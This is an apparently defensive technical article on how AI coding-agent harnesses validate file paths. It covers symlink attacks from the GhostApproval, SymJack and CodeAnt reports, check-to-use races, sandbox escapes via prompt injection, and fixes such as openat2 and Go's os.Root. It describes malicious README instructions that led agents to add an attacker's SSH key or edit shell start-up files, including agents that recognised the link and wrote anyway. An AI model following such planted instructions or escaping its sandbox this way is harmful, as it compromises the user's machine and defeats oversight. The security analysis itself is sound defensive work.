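A symbolic link can exist even when its target does not. Suppose /work/app/settings is a link to /home/dana/settings, which does not exist. fs.realpath reports that the path does not exist. A simple fallback then checks the parent directory, /work/app, finds it allowed, and approves the write. The operating system follows the link and creates the file in Dana's home directory. This gap is harmless for reads, since there is nothing to read, but serious for writes, because many programs look for optional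 settings files that most users never create.

A complete resolve_missing function has to check each name in the path in order, including the last. If a name is a link, the function continues from the path stored in the link, whether or not anything exists there. It stops at the first name that doesn't exist and appends that name and the rest of the path. For the example above, it returns /home/dana/settings, so the path fails the final comparison. Python's resolve method works this way by default, so safe_join handles such links correctly. A JavaScript program that relies on fs.realpath has to add this step itself.

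The program can also have the operating system check for links when it opens the file. The MCP library's documentation recommends the O_NOFOLLOW option for directories that other programs may be changing. With it, opening fails if the last component of the path is a link. On Linux and macOS, a program can also ask to create a file only if nothing has that name yet, which fails if a link has the name, even if the link's target is missing. Neither option detects links earlier in the path, so the program still has to resolve the parent directory.

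### What a text-only check covers

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a tool that checks agent definitions before converting them into settings for several harnesses. A definition contains an agent's instructions and the tools it may use. Each agent belongs to a permission tier. Agents in the "scribe" tier, meant for tasks such as writing documentation, may write only to the paths their definitions declare.

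In Madatha's pseudocode, the write check makes the path relative to the project, normalises it as text, rejects it if any `..` remains, and then tests whether it starts with one of the declared paths. These steps catch every path that uses `..` to get outside the declared paths. If the agent may write to `docs/`, for example, the check accepts `docs/guide.md`. It reduces `docs/../src/main.py` to `src/main.py` and rejects it as out of scope. It reduces `docs/../../secrets/key` to `../secrets/key` and rejects it because the remaining `..` shows that the path has left the project.

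The function in the pseudocode excludes neighbouring names only if the declared path ends in a slash. It refuses docs-old/plan.md when the declared path is docs/ but accepts it when the path is docs. It never looks at the disk, so it accepts docs/latest even if latest is a link to a file elsewhere. It examines paths only for agents in the scribe tier and returns early for all others, including those with shell access.

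These limits exist partly because the check runs before the agent starts work. The files it will write may not exist yet, and a link may appear later. A text check is worth doing because it can reject a definition that asks for too much, but something else has to check the path again when the agent writes. Madatha leaves that to the harness, and notes that several of the harnesses do little or nothing to enforce an agent definition's permissions while the agent runs.

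Checking only the text of a path is enough when there are no links to follow. For example, if a program keeps its files in its own memory, a path is only a label, and the normalised text identifies the file. LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a function that validates paths for virtual file systems, where paths need not refer to real files on disk. It rejects paths that go up to a parent directory or start with a Windows drive letter, and converts the rest to a uniform format. The function would be unsafe for a real directory, which may contain links that lead outside it.

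### Checking every file that a tool opens

Even a correct check protects only the paths that a program passes to it. A read tool opens one file, but a search tool may open thousands of files below its starting directory. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a report from a self-described automated security researcher, describes a server that refused to read a file through a link that led outside the allowed directory. The server's search tool checked only the starting directory, then followed the same link and returned the file's contents in its results.

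Eve reproduced this on a running copy of the server and told the maintainer on 9 September 2026, but had received no reply by the time of the public report. The remedy is to resolve every entry during the search and compare it with the allowed directory before the program reads or enters it. Eve examined several other file servers and found that Anthropic's Filesystem server, which people download about 2.8 million times a month, now does this.

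## What if a file in the project is a link to one outside it?

A harness that checks a symbolic link's location but not its target treats a file outside the workspace as part of the project. *GhostApproval*, which the security company Wiz released in July 2026, describes six popular coding assistants that wrote to outside files this way. Three asked the user to approve the change but showed the link's name instead of the target file. The other three wrote before asking or did not ask at all.

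### How a link gets into a project

Git, the program most developers use to store and share code, stores symbolic links along with ordinary files. For each link, it records the link's name and the path it points to, but not the contents of the file at that path. When a developer clones a repository, or copies it to her own machine, Git recreates the link, which then points to whatever is at that path on her disk. Git allows links to paths outside the project, since many of them are harmless.

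Suppose Dana clones a repository to /home/dana/shop, and it includes a link named settings.json that holds the path ../notes.txt. On the author's machine the link may have led nowhere, but on Dana's it leads to /home/dana/notes.txt. If she asks her agent to change a setting, a harness that checks only the link's own path, /home/dana/shop/settings.json, allows the edit because that path is inside the workspace. When the harness opens the path, the operating system follows the link, and the edit changes Dana's notes. An attacker who plants a link has to guess where the victim keeps her projects, because the stored path is fixed text and the operating system does not expand a tilde in it.

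Anthropic's Filesystem server had a related flaw. Lee and colleagues had already found in 2025 that six of seven products mishandled links that pointed outside the workspace. Wiz also looked at what the user sees when a product mishandles such a link.

### What Wiz found in six assistants

Wiz's test repository contained a link named project_settings.json and a README with instructions to add a line to it. In several demonstrations, the link led to the file that lists which SSH keys may log in to the user's account, and the new line was an attacker's key. The user only asked the agent to set up the project or follow the README. If the agent added the line, the attacker could log in without a password, provided that the machine accepts SSH connections, which many laptops don't. Another version of the test didn't require SSH access, because its link led to ~/.zshrc, the shell's start-up file.

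| Assistant | Behaviour in Wiz's tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | wrote first, then offered to undo | fixed in May 2026; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | wrote first, then showed Accept and Reject buttons | no confirmed fix |
| Augment | read and wrote without asking | new prompts for sensitive files; no announced fix for links |
| Claude Code | asked, but showed the link's name | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions warn about links |
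| Cursor | showed the change under the link's name | fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | asked, but showed the link's name | fixed in May 2026 |

In Windsurf and Amazon Q, the buttons could only reverse a change the agent had already made. That is enough to repair a damaged source file, but may not be enough if the agent has changed a list of login keys. An attacker who logs in before the user clicks Reject can set up another way in, and restoring the list won't remove it.

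Wiz reports testing reads through links only for Augment. The researchers made a link named config.json that pointed to a file of fake AWS credentials outside the workspace, then asked the agent about AWS keys in the project. Augment followed the link, displayed the file's contents in the chat and incorrectly said that the project had a hardcoded key. A developer who believed this might search her code for a secret that was in her home directory. It is unclear from this work how the other five assistants handled reads through links.

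In several tests, the model recognised that the file was not what its name suggested. In its reasoning, Claude Code's model described project_settings.json as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the prompt to approve the edit named only project_settings.json. A harness typically builds such a prompt from the path in the tool call, and includes the model's reasoning only if a programmer has arranged for it. Amazon Q's model also identified the link, and Augment's recognised a shell settings file, but both went ahead with the write.

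Wiz does not report how many attempts it made or how often the model obeyed the README. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Other researchers had found much the same weakness before Wiz published. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) describes a file copy that looked harmless in the approval prompt but overwrote the agent's configuration, so the attacker's code ran at the next restart.

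### Fixes since the reports

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, traced its flaw to a background program that all its editor plugins share and that did not validate links before version 1.69.0, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). One repair therefore covered the plugins for Visual Studio Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio. AWS offers no workaround for older versions, but the program normally updates itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

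Two groups reported link flaws to Cursor within eight days of each other, and their accounts differ. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes the flaw that MITRE records as CVE-2026-50549, in which Cursor wrote without approval if it could not resolve a path to its real location. Wiz uses the same CVE number for its own test, in which the user clicked Accept on a change labelled with the link's name. Both accounts give version 3.0 as the fix. Ravia dates that version's release to 2 April, while Wiz lists the fix under 5 June, the day Ravia says the flaw received its CVE number.

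Augment had promised Wiz an update but had not sent one by publication on 8 July. It has since added related protections. Version 0.34.0 of its command-line agent, released on 30 July according to Releasebot's *Augment Code Release Notes* (2026), requires approval before saving to sensitive paths. Since 14 September, according to Augment Code's *What's New* (2026), the editor plugins also prompt the user before the agent reads .env files, private keys, and files with names that suggest credentials or secrets.

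Neither change clearly closes the gap. The new prompt for reads depends on how a file looks. The link in Wiz's test was named config.json, which shouldn't trigger the prompt, but the name of the file it pointed to contains "credentials", which should. The notes don't specify whether the plugin resolves a link before checking the name. The protection for writes appears only in the notes for the command-line agent, which Augment rebuilt on different software in November. No fix for links appears in any of Augment's notes from 30 July to 24 November.

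It is also unclear whether Windsurf now resolves links inside the project or waits for approval before writing. Its owner, Cognition, acknowledged Wiz's report on 23 June, almost four months after receiving it. Release notes from Devin (2026), another Cognition product, announce a prompt that lets the agent ask to add a folder outside the workspace. This helps when an agent openly requests another folder, but it doesn't show that Windsurf has changed how it handles links.

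### Did the user consent?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report the day after receiving it. It replied that its threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to withstand, did not cover a malicious link in a directory the user had trusted, followed by an edit the user had approved. Developers have to confirm that they trust a new directory when they start Claude Code in it.

There is a reasonable case for this position. A developer who trusts a hostile repository is exposed in many ways that don't involve links, since its tests and build scripts can contain any code. A vendor therefore could not guarantee safety in such a directory. Plaskett notes that vendors generally treat a malicious workspace as the user's responsibility once she has accepted it.

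Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. A user who approves an edit to project_settings.json has agreed to change a project file. The prompt doesn't show that the edit will change her login keys, so she has no chance to refuse. Trusting the directory at the start doesn't cover every later action, because Claude Code still asks about individual edits. The user can therefore expect each prompt to name the file that will change.

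Other evidence supports Wiz on this point. Plaskett makes vendors responsible for protecting files outside the workspace, which is where these writes landed. When discussing another Claude Code feature, he also quotes a category of flaw in which permission prompts display "different information than what will actually be executed". AWS, Google and Cursor all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. In the same bulletin, AWS also gave a CVE number to a second flaw, in which opening a workspace could run commands from its configuration files, even though the attack worked only if the user had trusted the workspace when asked.

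The vendors' decisions are weaker evidence than a simple count suggests, though. Amazon Q wrote before asking, so AWS could not have argued that the user had approved the edit. Cursor's editor doesn't ask for trust in a workspace by default, so Cursor could not rely on that step either. Cursor also rejected Ravia's report at first, saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, and reopened the case only after he went to its security team. Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out, so one of the vendors Wiz cites in its favour is its own parent company. Wiz did rate the flaw in Google's product as critical.

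The companies also disagree about when Claude Code began to warn about links. Wiz wrote that current versions, from 2.1.173, resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic replied that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. However, Wiz lists the affected version as 2.1.42, which by Anthropic's account should have included the warning. Wiz's account does not resolve the discrepancy. The early warning may not have covered every target, or Wiz may have made its recordings with an older version.

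In practice, the two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. According to a description quoted in SecurityWeek's report on SymJack, the hardened Claude Code resolves links before asking the user and shows the real destination in the prompt. Anthropic could consider this an improvement without calling the old prompt a vulnerability.

### A link made by one process and followed by another

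Links can come with the repository, or the agent can create them during a session. An operating-system sandbox may allow this even when it blocks every write outside the workspace.

Suppose a sandbox lets shell commands write only in /work/app, and a command creates a link there, named output, that points to /home/dana/reports. The sandbox allows this because the link only stores the path as text, and creating it writes nothing outside /work/app. If the same command then tries to write to output/summary.txt, the operating system follows the link, finds that the destination is outside /work/app, and blocks the write.

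Now the agent uses its built-in file tool to write to output/summary.txt. This tool runs in the harness, outside the sandbox and with all of Dana's permissions. If the harness checks only the text of the path, it treats /work/app/output/summary.txt as inside the workspace and writes without asking. The operating system follows the link again, but this time no sandbox applies, so the file ends up in /home/dana/reports.

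Claude Code had this flaw before version 2.1.64. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* explains that neither the sandboxed command nor the unsandboxed program could write outside the workspace on its own, but together they could write anywhere, which might let an attacker run code outside the sandbox. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed a prompt injection, meaning text in the model's context that made it run the command. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) lists two severity scores, 10.0 under an older scoring system and 7.7 under a newer one that accounts for such preconditions.

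Anthropic accepted this report as a vulnerability, which is consistent with its answer to Wiz, because here the user approved nothing. But the case weakens the argument from trust. Even if Dana inspected every file before she trusted the directory, she would not have found the link, because it was not there yet. A scanner that looks for suspicious links when Git clones a repository, such as the one Wiz sells, would miss it for the same reason.

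Ravia similarly observes of Cursor that in most software a remote attacker can't create links on somebody else's machine, so programmers have had little reason to prepare for it. A coding agent can create the link for the attacker if it reads malicious instructions in a web page or a message from an MCP server. The user only has to make an ordinary request that leads the agent to that text.

Other parts of a harness besides the built-in file tools also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code, for example, can manage Git worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository in separate directories. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (July 2026) describes how an attacker could manipulate links during worktree operations, overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. Fixing only the write tool therefore leaves the same problem wherever else the harness acts on a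 path that a sandboxed command can change.

### Resolve, show, then write

Wiz recommends that a harness resolve links before it displays a prompt, warn explicitly if the resolved path is outside the workspace, and never write before the user has approved. In simplified form, a write tool that asks about every edit would work like this:

```
write(requested, new_text):
    real = resolve(requested)
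    if real is inside the workspace:
        answer = ask("Edit " + real, new_text)
    else:
        answer = ask("OUTSIDE THE WORKSPACE: "
                     + requested + " leads to " + real, new_text)
    if answer is not "yes": stop
    write new_text to real
```

Here `resolve` has to handle missing files and broken links, or the prompt may again show a harmless name. The prompt for an outside file shows the link's name, so the user can see which request led to the edit, and the resolved path, so she can see what will change. The last line writes to the resolved path, so the harness uses the path the user saw. Somebody could still replace a directory in that path with a link while she reads the prompt, a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

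Many developers let the agent edit project files without asking. The harness can then skip the first prompt but not the second, because permission to edit the project doesn't cover files outside it. The harness still has to base its decision on the resolved path, because otherwise a link could let the agent write anywhere without asking.

An editor that shows changes in place can still meet the last of Wiz's requirements by displaying the proposed text in its window and leaving the file on disk unchanged until the user accepts it. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS did something similar for whole commands by keeping their changes in a holding area.

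A vendor can stop a sandboxed command from creating links that lead outside the project, or make the file tool resolve every path before it writes. NVD's description of the Claude Code flaw emphasises that the sandbox had not prevented such links. Resolving paths is the more general fix because it also catches links that came with the repository. Running the file tool under the same limits as shell commands would be safer still, because the operating system would then block the write even if the harness had made a mistake.

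Warnings about outside files work only if they are accurate, because false ones add to approval fatigue. Cursor prompts for approval before editing external files, but a user complained in the forum thread *External file edit protection triggers for files inside multi-root workspace folders* that the prompt also appeared for folders that belonged to the workspace. A reply confirmed the bug. Cursor did not update its record of the workspace when the user added a folder, so the agent treated the files there as external.

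### Why not refuse all links?

A harness that refused to follow any link would be simpler to get right, but it would break ordinary work in many projects. For example, coding assistants look for their standing instructions under different filenames, so Levin, in *[RFC 1/2] AI*, proposed that the Linux kernel keep one set of instructions in a single file, with links to it from the names that seven assistants expect. Under a complete ban on links, an assistant that looked for CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules could not read those instructions.

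These links stay inside the repository, as do most links that JavaScript package managers create between the packages of one project, so a harness that resolves them can follow them safely. A ban on links that lead outside the project would allow both kinds but would still block other legitimate links. A Python virtual environment, which holds a project's own set of libraries, usually contains a link to the Python interpreter installed elsewhere on the machine. The build tool Bazel stores its output in a cache outside the project and puts links to it in the project directory. Researchers often link a project to a large dataset on another disk because a copy would not fit.

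Agents mostly need to read or run the files these links lead to, and seldom need to edit them. A harness can therefore let the developer add the dataset or the build cache to the directories the agent may read, and still ask before any write there. If a link leads to a directory that nobody has added, the harness would show the prompt with both paths for reads as well as writes.

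## Can a path change between the check and the use?

A path can change between the check and the use if another process can write to the directories along it. A harness usually resolves a path and approves it, then passes the same path to the operating system, which resolves it again to open the file. If the other process has replaced a directory with a link in between, the second lookup leads to a different file. In *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, Jha describes such a check-to-use race in Claude Code, which the security company CodeAnt reported to Anthropic in July 2026. Claude Code overwrote files outside the workspace even though it had checked the path twice.

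### Two processes and one path

Suppose the workspace is /work/app and the agent needs to write to build/report.txt. A test runner the agent started earlier is still running in the background, in a sandbox that lets it write only in /work/app.

| Step | Harness | Test runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | resolves /work/app/build/report.txt and finds it inside /work/app | |
| 2 | approves the write | |
| 3 | | renames build, then creates a link called build that points to /home/dana/reports |
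| 4 | opens /work/app/build/report.txt by name | |
| 5 | writes to /home/dana/reports/report.txt, because the operating system follows the link | |

The harness's check was correct at step 1, when `build` was still an ordinary directory. Opening the resolved path would not have helped, because it was identical to the path the model supplied. The test runner also stayed within its limits, since it only renamed a directory and created a link inside the workspace. The harness was the process that wrote outside the workspace, and it did so with all of Dana's permissions.

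In older accounts of this race, the second process typically belongs to another user of a shared computer. But a coding agent can start that process itself, because it runs a project's tests, build scripts and libraries.

The harness could resolve the path again just before opening the file. This leaves less time for a change, but resolving the path and opening the file are still separate requests to the operating system, and another process can change the path between them.

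### What earlier research found about checking by name

Unix programmers met this problem decades ago in programs that run with more permissions than the person who starts them. A printing program, for example, might be able to read every file but should print only those its user may read. The Unix call access reports whether the user may open a given path. The program would call access, then open the path if the user had permission. An attacker could change a link in the path after the check but before the open, so that the program opened a file the user was not allowed to read.

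Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, name a 1996 paper by Bishop and Dilger as the standard work on the subject. Bishop and Dilger took apart a real case from a 1993 security advisory and discussed ways to find the same pattern in C programs by analysing their source code. Dean and Hu then proved something that programmers had long believed, which is that no sequence of such checks is safe under three assumptions:

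- The program can check permission only through the path, and not through a file it has already opened.
- No single call both checks permission and returns the open file or some other fixed identifier for it.
- The attacker can win every race, meaning that she can always make her change between two of the program's calls.

In the proof, the attacker puts a permitted file at the path before each check and the forbidden file there before every other call. All the checks succeed, and all the other calls reach the same forbidden file, so the program finds no inconsistency no matter how many calls it adds.

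Dean and Hu tried to avoid the third assumption by making the attacker win many races in a row. Their program checked and opened the file once, then repeated both calls k times and confirmed each time that it had opened the same file. An attacker had to win 2k + 1 races. If the races are independent and she wins each with probability p, she succeeds with a probability of about p^(2k+1). With k = 7 and p = 0.1, that is 0.1^15, or one in a quadrillion. Early measurements looked encouraging, since even without the extra rounds their attack on a FreeBSD machine succeeded only 14 times in a million attempts.

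The outcomes of the races turned out not to be independent or left to chance. In a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) slowed the program down by giving it paths through thousands of nested directories, which made it wait for the disk. They also found a way to tell when each call had begun. With k = 7, the setting Dean and Hu had suggested, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. The attack also worked against more than 100 extra rounds. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) later broke another probabilistic defence.

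These success rates come from machines that are now twenty years old, but the proof doesn't depend on the hardware. It applies to a harness that checks a path by name and then opens it by name. To fix this, the harness needs a single operation that both checks the location and opens the file, as the proof's second assumption suggests.

### The race in Claude Code

On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. The built-in file tools, including Edit, run outside it. In acceptEdits mode, Claude Code automatically approves edits inside the workspace.

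According to Jha, the Edit tool resolved the path when it decided on permission, then resolved it again later and compared the results. It then created any missing directories, wrote the new text to a temporary file, and moved that file to the target path. These last steps used the path by name. Creating directories gave other processes time to act after the final check. A new directory on the disk also signaled that the check was over, so another process could act at the right moment without relying on chance timing, as in the attack by Borisov and colleagues.

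At that point, a sandboxed process swapped a directory on the path for a link it had prepared. It did this in one operation, so the path was never broken. The Edit tool guarded against a link in the last position of the path, but the swapped directory was further up.

CodeAnt compared the attack with several attempts that should have failed or done no harm:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit tool asked directly to change an outside file | Claude Code refused |
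| Sandboxed process wrote directly to the outside file | macOS blocked the write |
| Edit tool used the prepared path, with no exchange | only a file in the workspace changed |
| Edit tool used the prepared path, with the exchange | outside file replaced, with no refusal in the log |
| Same, with a development server watching the outside file | server ran the new code |

The attacks in the last two rows both worked in three consecutive runs. To do more than overwrite a file, the final attack needs a program that reloads source files when they change. Many developers have one running.

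CodeAnt replaced the language model with a local stand-in that always gave the same output. The results are good evidence of a flaw in the harness, but they don't show how often a real model would make the edit that an attacker needs. The day after it received the report, Anthropic asked how a repository could realistically cause the race. CodeAnt answered with a test that fails because a file is missing, with an error message that gives the path where the file should be. When a developer asks the agent to fix the test, the agent creates the file. The repository controls both the path in the error message and the process waiting to make the swap.

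Anthropic confirmed the behaviour on 24 July, two days after the first report, and rated it 7.7 out of 10. It paid a reward on 10 August. Jha reports no confirmed fix and names no range of affected versions. CodeAnt ran its tests on version 2.1.217, on a Mac with an Apple processor. It also read the Write tool's code and found the same steps in the same order, but did not test that tool.

Until there is a fix, Jha advises developers to approve edits one at a time when they work with code they don't control. This slows an attack and gives the user a chance to notice an odd request, but it doesn't remove the gap between the check and the use. In GhostApproval, the prompt named a link without showing where it led, whereas here it would name a path that really is inside the project when the user reads it.

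Other products have the same weakness. *Bad Vibes*, a 2026 Black Hat Asia talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, describes escapes that combine a sandboxed command with an unsandboxed file tool, as in Claude Code's earlier link flaw. Their example is a function that resolves a path before a later write, so an attacker could win a race by changing the path in between. They reported 13 sandbox escapes in five products, including Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, but don't say how many were races. An attacker often didn't need a race, because most of the agents, like Cursor, fell back on the unresolved path if a file didn't exist yet.

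### Opening files from a directory handle

When a process opens a file or directory, the operating system gives it a handle, which Linux and macOS call a file descriptor. The handle stays attached to that file or directory even if somebody renames it or puts something else at its old path. The system looks up a path again each time a process uses it, so the same path can lead to a different file later.

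Unix systems have a call named openat that takes a directory handle and a name, and looks the name up in that directory. It doesn't confine a program by default, because it accepts absolute paths, two dots and links that lead outside. A harness can use it safely by opening one directory at a time and refusing links. In simplified form, the writer that Jha recommends works like this:

```
root = open_directory("/work/app")

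write(path, new_text):
    dir = root
    for each name in path except the last:
        if name is "..": refuse
        if name does not exist in dir: create it there
        dir = open_directory(name, within dir, refuse links)
    temp = create a temporary file within dir
    write new_text to temp
    rename temp, within dir, to the last name in path
```

The harness checks each directory by opening it, so there is no gap between the check and the opening. If the test runner replaces `build` with a link before the harness opens it, the harness finds the link and stops. If the test runner replaces it afterward, the harness already has a handle on the original directory and writes the report there, even if that directory has been renamed.

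A handle also keeps referring to its directory if somebody moves that directory out of the workspace, so the harness would then write outside the workspace. A process sandboxed to the workspace can't make that move. An unrestricted process running as Dana can, but it could already write to her files directly.

Every file tool in the harness has to use this writer, because any tool that still opens files by name would have the old flaw. Jha recommends automated tests that swap a directory after the permission check and confirm that the outside file stays unchanged. Ordinary tests would rarely catch the error, since nothing changes the directories while they run.

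### openat2 on Linux

Refusing every link is too strict for many projects, which use links between their own directories. Linux's newer `openat2` call can follow those links while keeping the whole lookup inside one directory. The program passes a directory handle, a path and the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option. According to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*, the call then fails if any step of the lookup leaves that directory, whether through `..`, a link or an absolute path. It also refuses every link that stores an absolute path, even one that points inside the directory.

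Paths containing `..` are particularly difficult because a directory can move during the lookup. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, gives the example of a path that goes down three levels, through `a/b/c`, and then up two. If another process moves `c` up one level while the lookup is there, the two steps up end one level too high. When `openat2` can't rule out an escape from the allowed directory, it returns an error, and the program can try again.

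A separate option, RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, refuses links anywhere in the path, whereas O_NOFOLLOW covers only the last component.

openat2 requires Linux 5.6 or later, and the standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it, so a programmer has to call it by its system call number. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent option, which replaced an earlier one that a bug had made insecure. openat2 can open and create files, but it can't create directories or rename anything. A program that writes through temporary files can open the target's parent directory with openat2 and do the remaining steps relative to that handle.

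### os.Root in Go

Go has offered the same protection on several operating systems since version 1.24, released in 2025. A program calls os.OpenRoot with a directory and receives a Root, which holds a handle on that directory. The program then opens files through the Root, using relative paths. As Neil explains, a Root follows links that stay inside its directory and returns an error for those that don't. On Unix systems, including macOS, it uses openat and related calls. On Windows, the open handle also prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the directory. The first version could not rename files, but Go has since added functions for this and for creating nested directories (Go, 2024).

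Root lacks this protection when Go code runs as JavaScript. Go then uses the file functions of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and none of them works like openat. Root has to check links before it opens the file, so the path can change between the two steps. This matters for coding agents because many harnesses, including Claude Code, contain JavaScript. A harness that depends on the Node.js functions would need a component in another language to open files relative to a handle, which is more work than adding another check.

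Root has also had flaws. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (July 2026) describes one in which Root followed a link out of its directory if the link was the last part of a path ending in a slash. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* traces this to O_NOFOLLOW, which doesn't stop the operating system from following a link when a slash comes after it. Go fixed the flaw in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5.

A flaw published in April was a check-to-use race. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026), the function that changes a file's permission flags checked for a link leading outside, then made the change with an option meant to stop Linux from following links. Linux silently ignored the option, so a link that appeared after the check could redirect the change to an outside file. NVD's *CVE-2026-32282* (2026) lists 1.25.9 and 1.26.2 as the first fixed versions.

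Both flaws show how hard this code is to write correctly, even for the people who maintain the language. This is a reason to use a shared library, whose maintainers can fix an error once for every program that uses it. Developers still have to rebuild their programs with the fixed version.

### Hard links and mounts

A hard link is a second, equivalent name for a file. Unlike a symbolic link, it doesn't store a path. Suppose /work/app/notes.txt and /home/dana/notes.txt are two names for one file. Resolving the first path never leads outside /work/app, so openat2 and os.Root both allow it. Canonicalisation doesn't help either, because there is no symbolic link to resolve.

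Reading through the hard link reveals the file's contents. If the harness edits the file in place, the text changes under both names. If it instead writes a temporary file and renames it to notes.txt, only notes.txt in the workspace has the new text, and Dana's other file is unchanged.

A harness can detect hard links because the operating system counts each file's names. But refusing every file with more than one name would block library files that some package managers share between projects through hard links. Hard links are less dangerous than symbolic links in one respect. Git doesn't store them, so a cloned repository can't contain one. A process on Dana's machine has to create the link, and the sandbox's rules determine whether an agent's commands can do that.

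A mount makes a disk or directory appear at a chosen place in the file system. If an administrator has mounted /home/dana/reports at /work/app/reports, neither RESOLVE_BENEATH nor os.Root prevents access to it. Neil explains that os.Root is meant to guard against things ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links, and this kind of mount requires administrator rights. On Linux, a program can add the option RESOLVE_NO_XDEV to refuse any path that crosses into a mount below the starting directory. The manual advises making this option configurable, because many users have legitimate mounts. According to Go's documentation, os.Root also doesn't block device files or the special files in /proc, where Linux exposes details of running programs.

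### Paths as typed values

A safe opening function protects only the accesses that go through it, and programmers sometimes forget to use it. For example, the file server that Eve examined checked links when it read a file but not when it searched a directory. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proposes a way to make the check impossible to skip. Its system, ELBA, has the model write small programs in the language Haskell instead of calling tools one at a time. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if any function would receive the wrong kind of value.

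In the version for files, an authorised path has its own type, Path, separate from ordinary text. A program can't make a Path from text alone. It receives one for its allowed directory and can derive others from it with the `//` operator, so `root // "input.txt"` stands for a file in that directory. The functions that read and write files accept only a Path, so a program that passes them the text "/etc/passwd" fails the type check and never runs.

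Security researchers call such a value a capability, because holding it gives a program access. An agent can also give a subagent the Path of a single subdirectory, and the subagent then cannot refer to anything above that subdirectory.

The type checker has no information about links on the disk, so `//` checks containment at run time. It follows symbolic links and rejects a result outside the starting directory. The read or write is a separate, later operation. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss races or open handles. If a Path stores the resolved path as text, another process can replace a directory between the check and the read or write, as in the timeline above. The type then proves that the program checked the path earlier, but the path may no longer lead to the same file.

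The delay between the check and the use could be long. Haskell normally postpones a calculation until something needs its result, then reuses that result. Zhou and colleagues give `//` the type of an ordinary calculation, so the check may happen just before the first read. But a program that keeps the Path and uses it again an hour later would probably rely on the old check.

The proof shows that any property Haskell enforces for every program that passes the type check also holds for programs the model writes. Haskell can ensure that every file access uses a Path, but it can't control what other processes do to the disk, so the proof doesn't settle whether a path can change between the check and the use. The experiments don't settle this either, because they measure the system's two other uses, which are tracking where data came from and controlling where it may go.

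The race is harder to trigger in ELBA than in Claude Code because ELBA's file functions can only read, write and list. The model's program can't create a link or start another process, so an attacker needs another program, already running, to change the path. A coding agent that runs a project's tests would provide such a program.

A Path could instead hold a handle on the allowed directory and a relative path, which the read function would pass to openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH. The type checker would then ensure that every access uses this function, and the operating system would keep each lookup inside the directory. Go's Root also keeps lookups inside the directory, but the type checker doesn't enforce its use, so a program can still call the ordinary open function with any path.

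## What does an operating-system sandbox enforce, and what does it leave out?

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a command and every process it starts can open. It doesn't restrict the parts of a coding agent that run outside it, which in Claude Code include the built-in file tools. Default settings may also let sandboxed commands read most of the disk, and a mistake in generating the sandbox's rules can expose directories the developer did not mean to share.

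### Command text and the files a command opens

The harness applies permission rules to the text of a shell command, but that text may not include the names of the files the command will open. If Dana's rules block any command containing .env, the agent can still run a Python script that opens the file. Reading the script first would help in simple cases, but computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what a program will do from its text.

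Text matching can also miss ordinary variations of the same command. Claude Code keeps a list of commands to run outside its sandbox, written in the same syntax as its permission rules for the shell. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, as of 21 October 2026, an entry for docker doesn't match `/usr/local/bin/docker`, the full path of the same program, or a script that calls docker internally. A missed match is harmless here because the command stays in the sandbox, but in a deny rule it would let the command run.

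A command's text can be misleading even when the harness recognises the program. A variable set in front of a command, as in `FOO=bar npm test`, can change which program runs, so Claude Code doesn't approve such commands automatically, even inside the sandbox. According to Plaskett, many reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code's shell tools involved commands that the harness had classed as read-only but could write files or run other programs.

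Permission rules are still useful for deciding whether a command should run. A sandbox might allow code to be uploaded to an approved server, while Dana may want to be asked first. According to *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (Vaughan, 2026), the approval policy determines when Codex prompts for confirmation, the sandbox determines what is technically possible, and an action must pass both.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

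A program must open files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. When Dana's Python script tries to open .env, the kernel applies the sandbox's rules to the file, regardless of how the script produced the name. It does this while opening the file, after following any links, so sandboxed commands don't have the gap between check and use that causes problems for a harness.

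On macOS, all three products use Seatbelt. The harness generates a policy, a list of rules that allow or deny operations such as reading and writing, and starts the command under it. A rule can name one file, a directory with everything below it, or a regular expression that may match many paths. Cursor has published some of its rules, including a pattern that denies writes to .git/config in any directory. Seatbelt compares resolved paths, so Anthropic tells developers on macOS, in its guide to sandbox environments, to allow /private/tmp and not the link /tmp.

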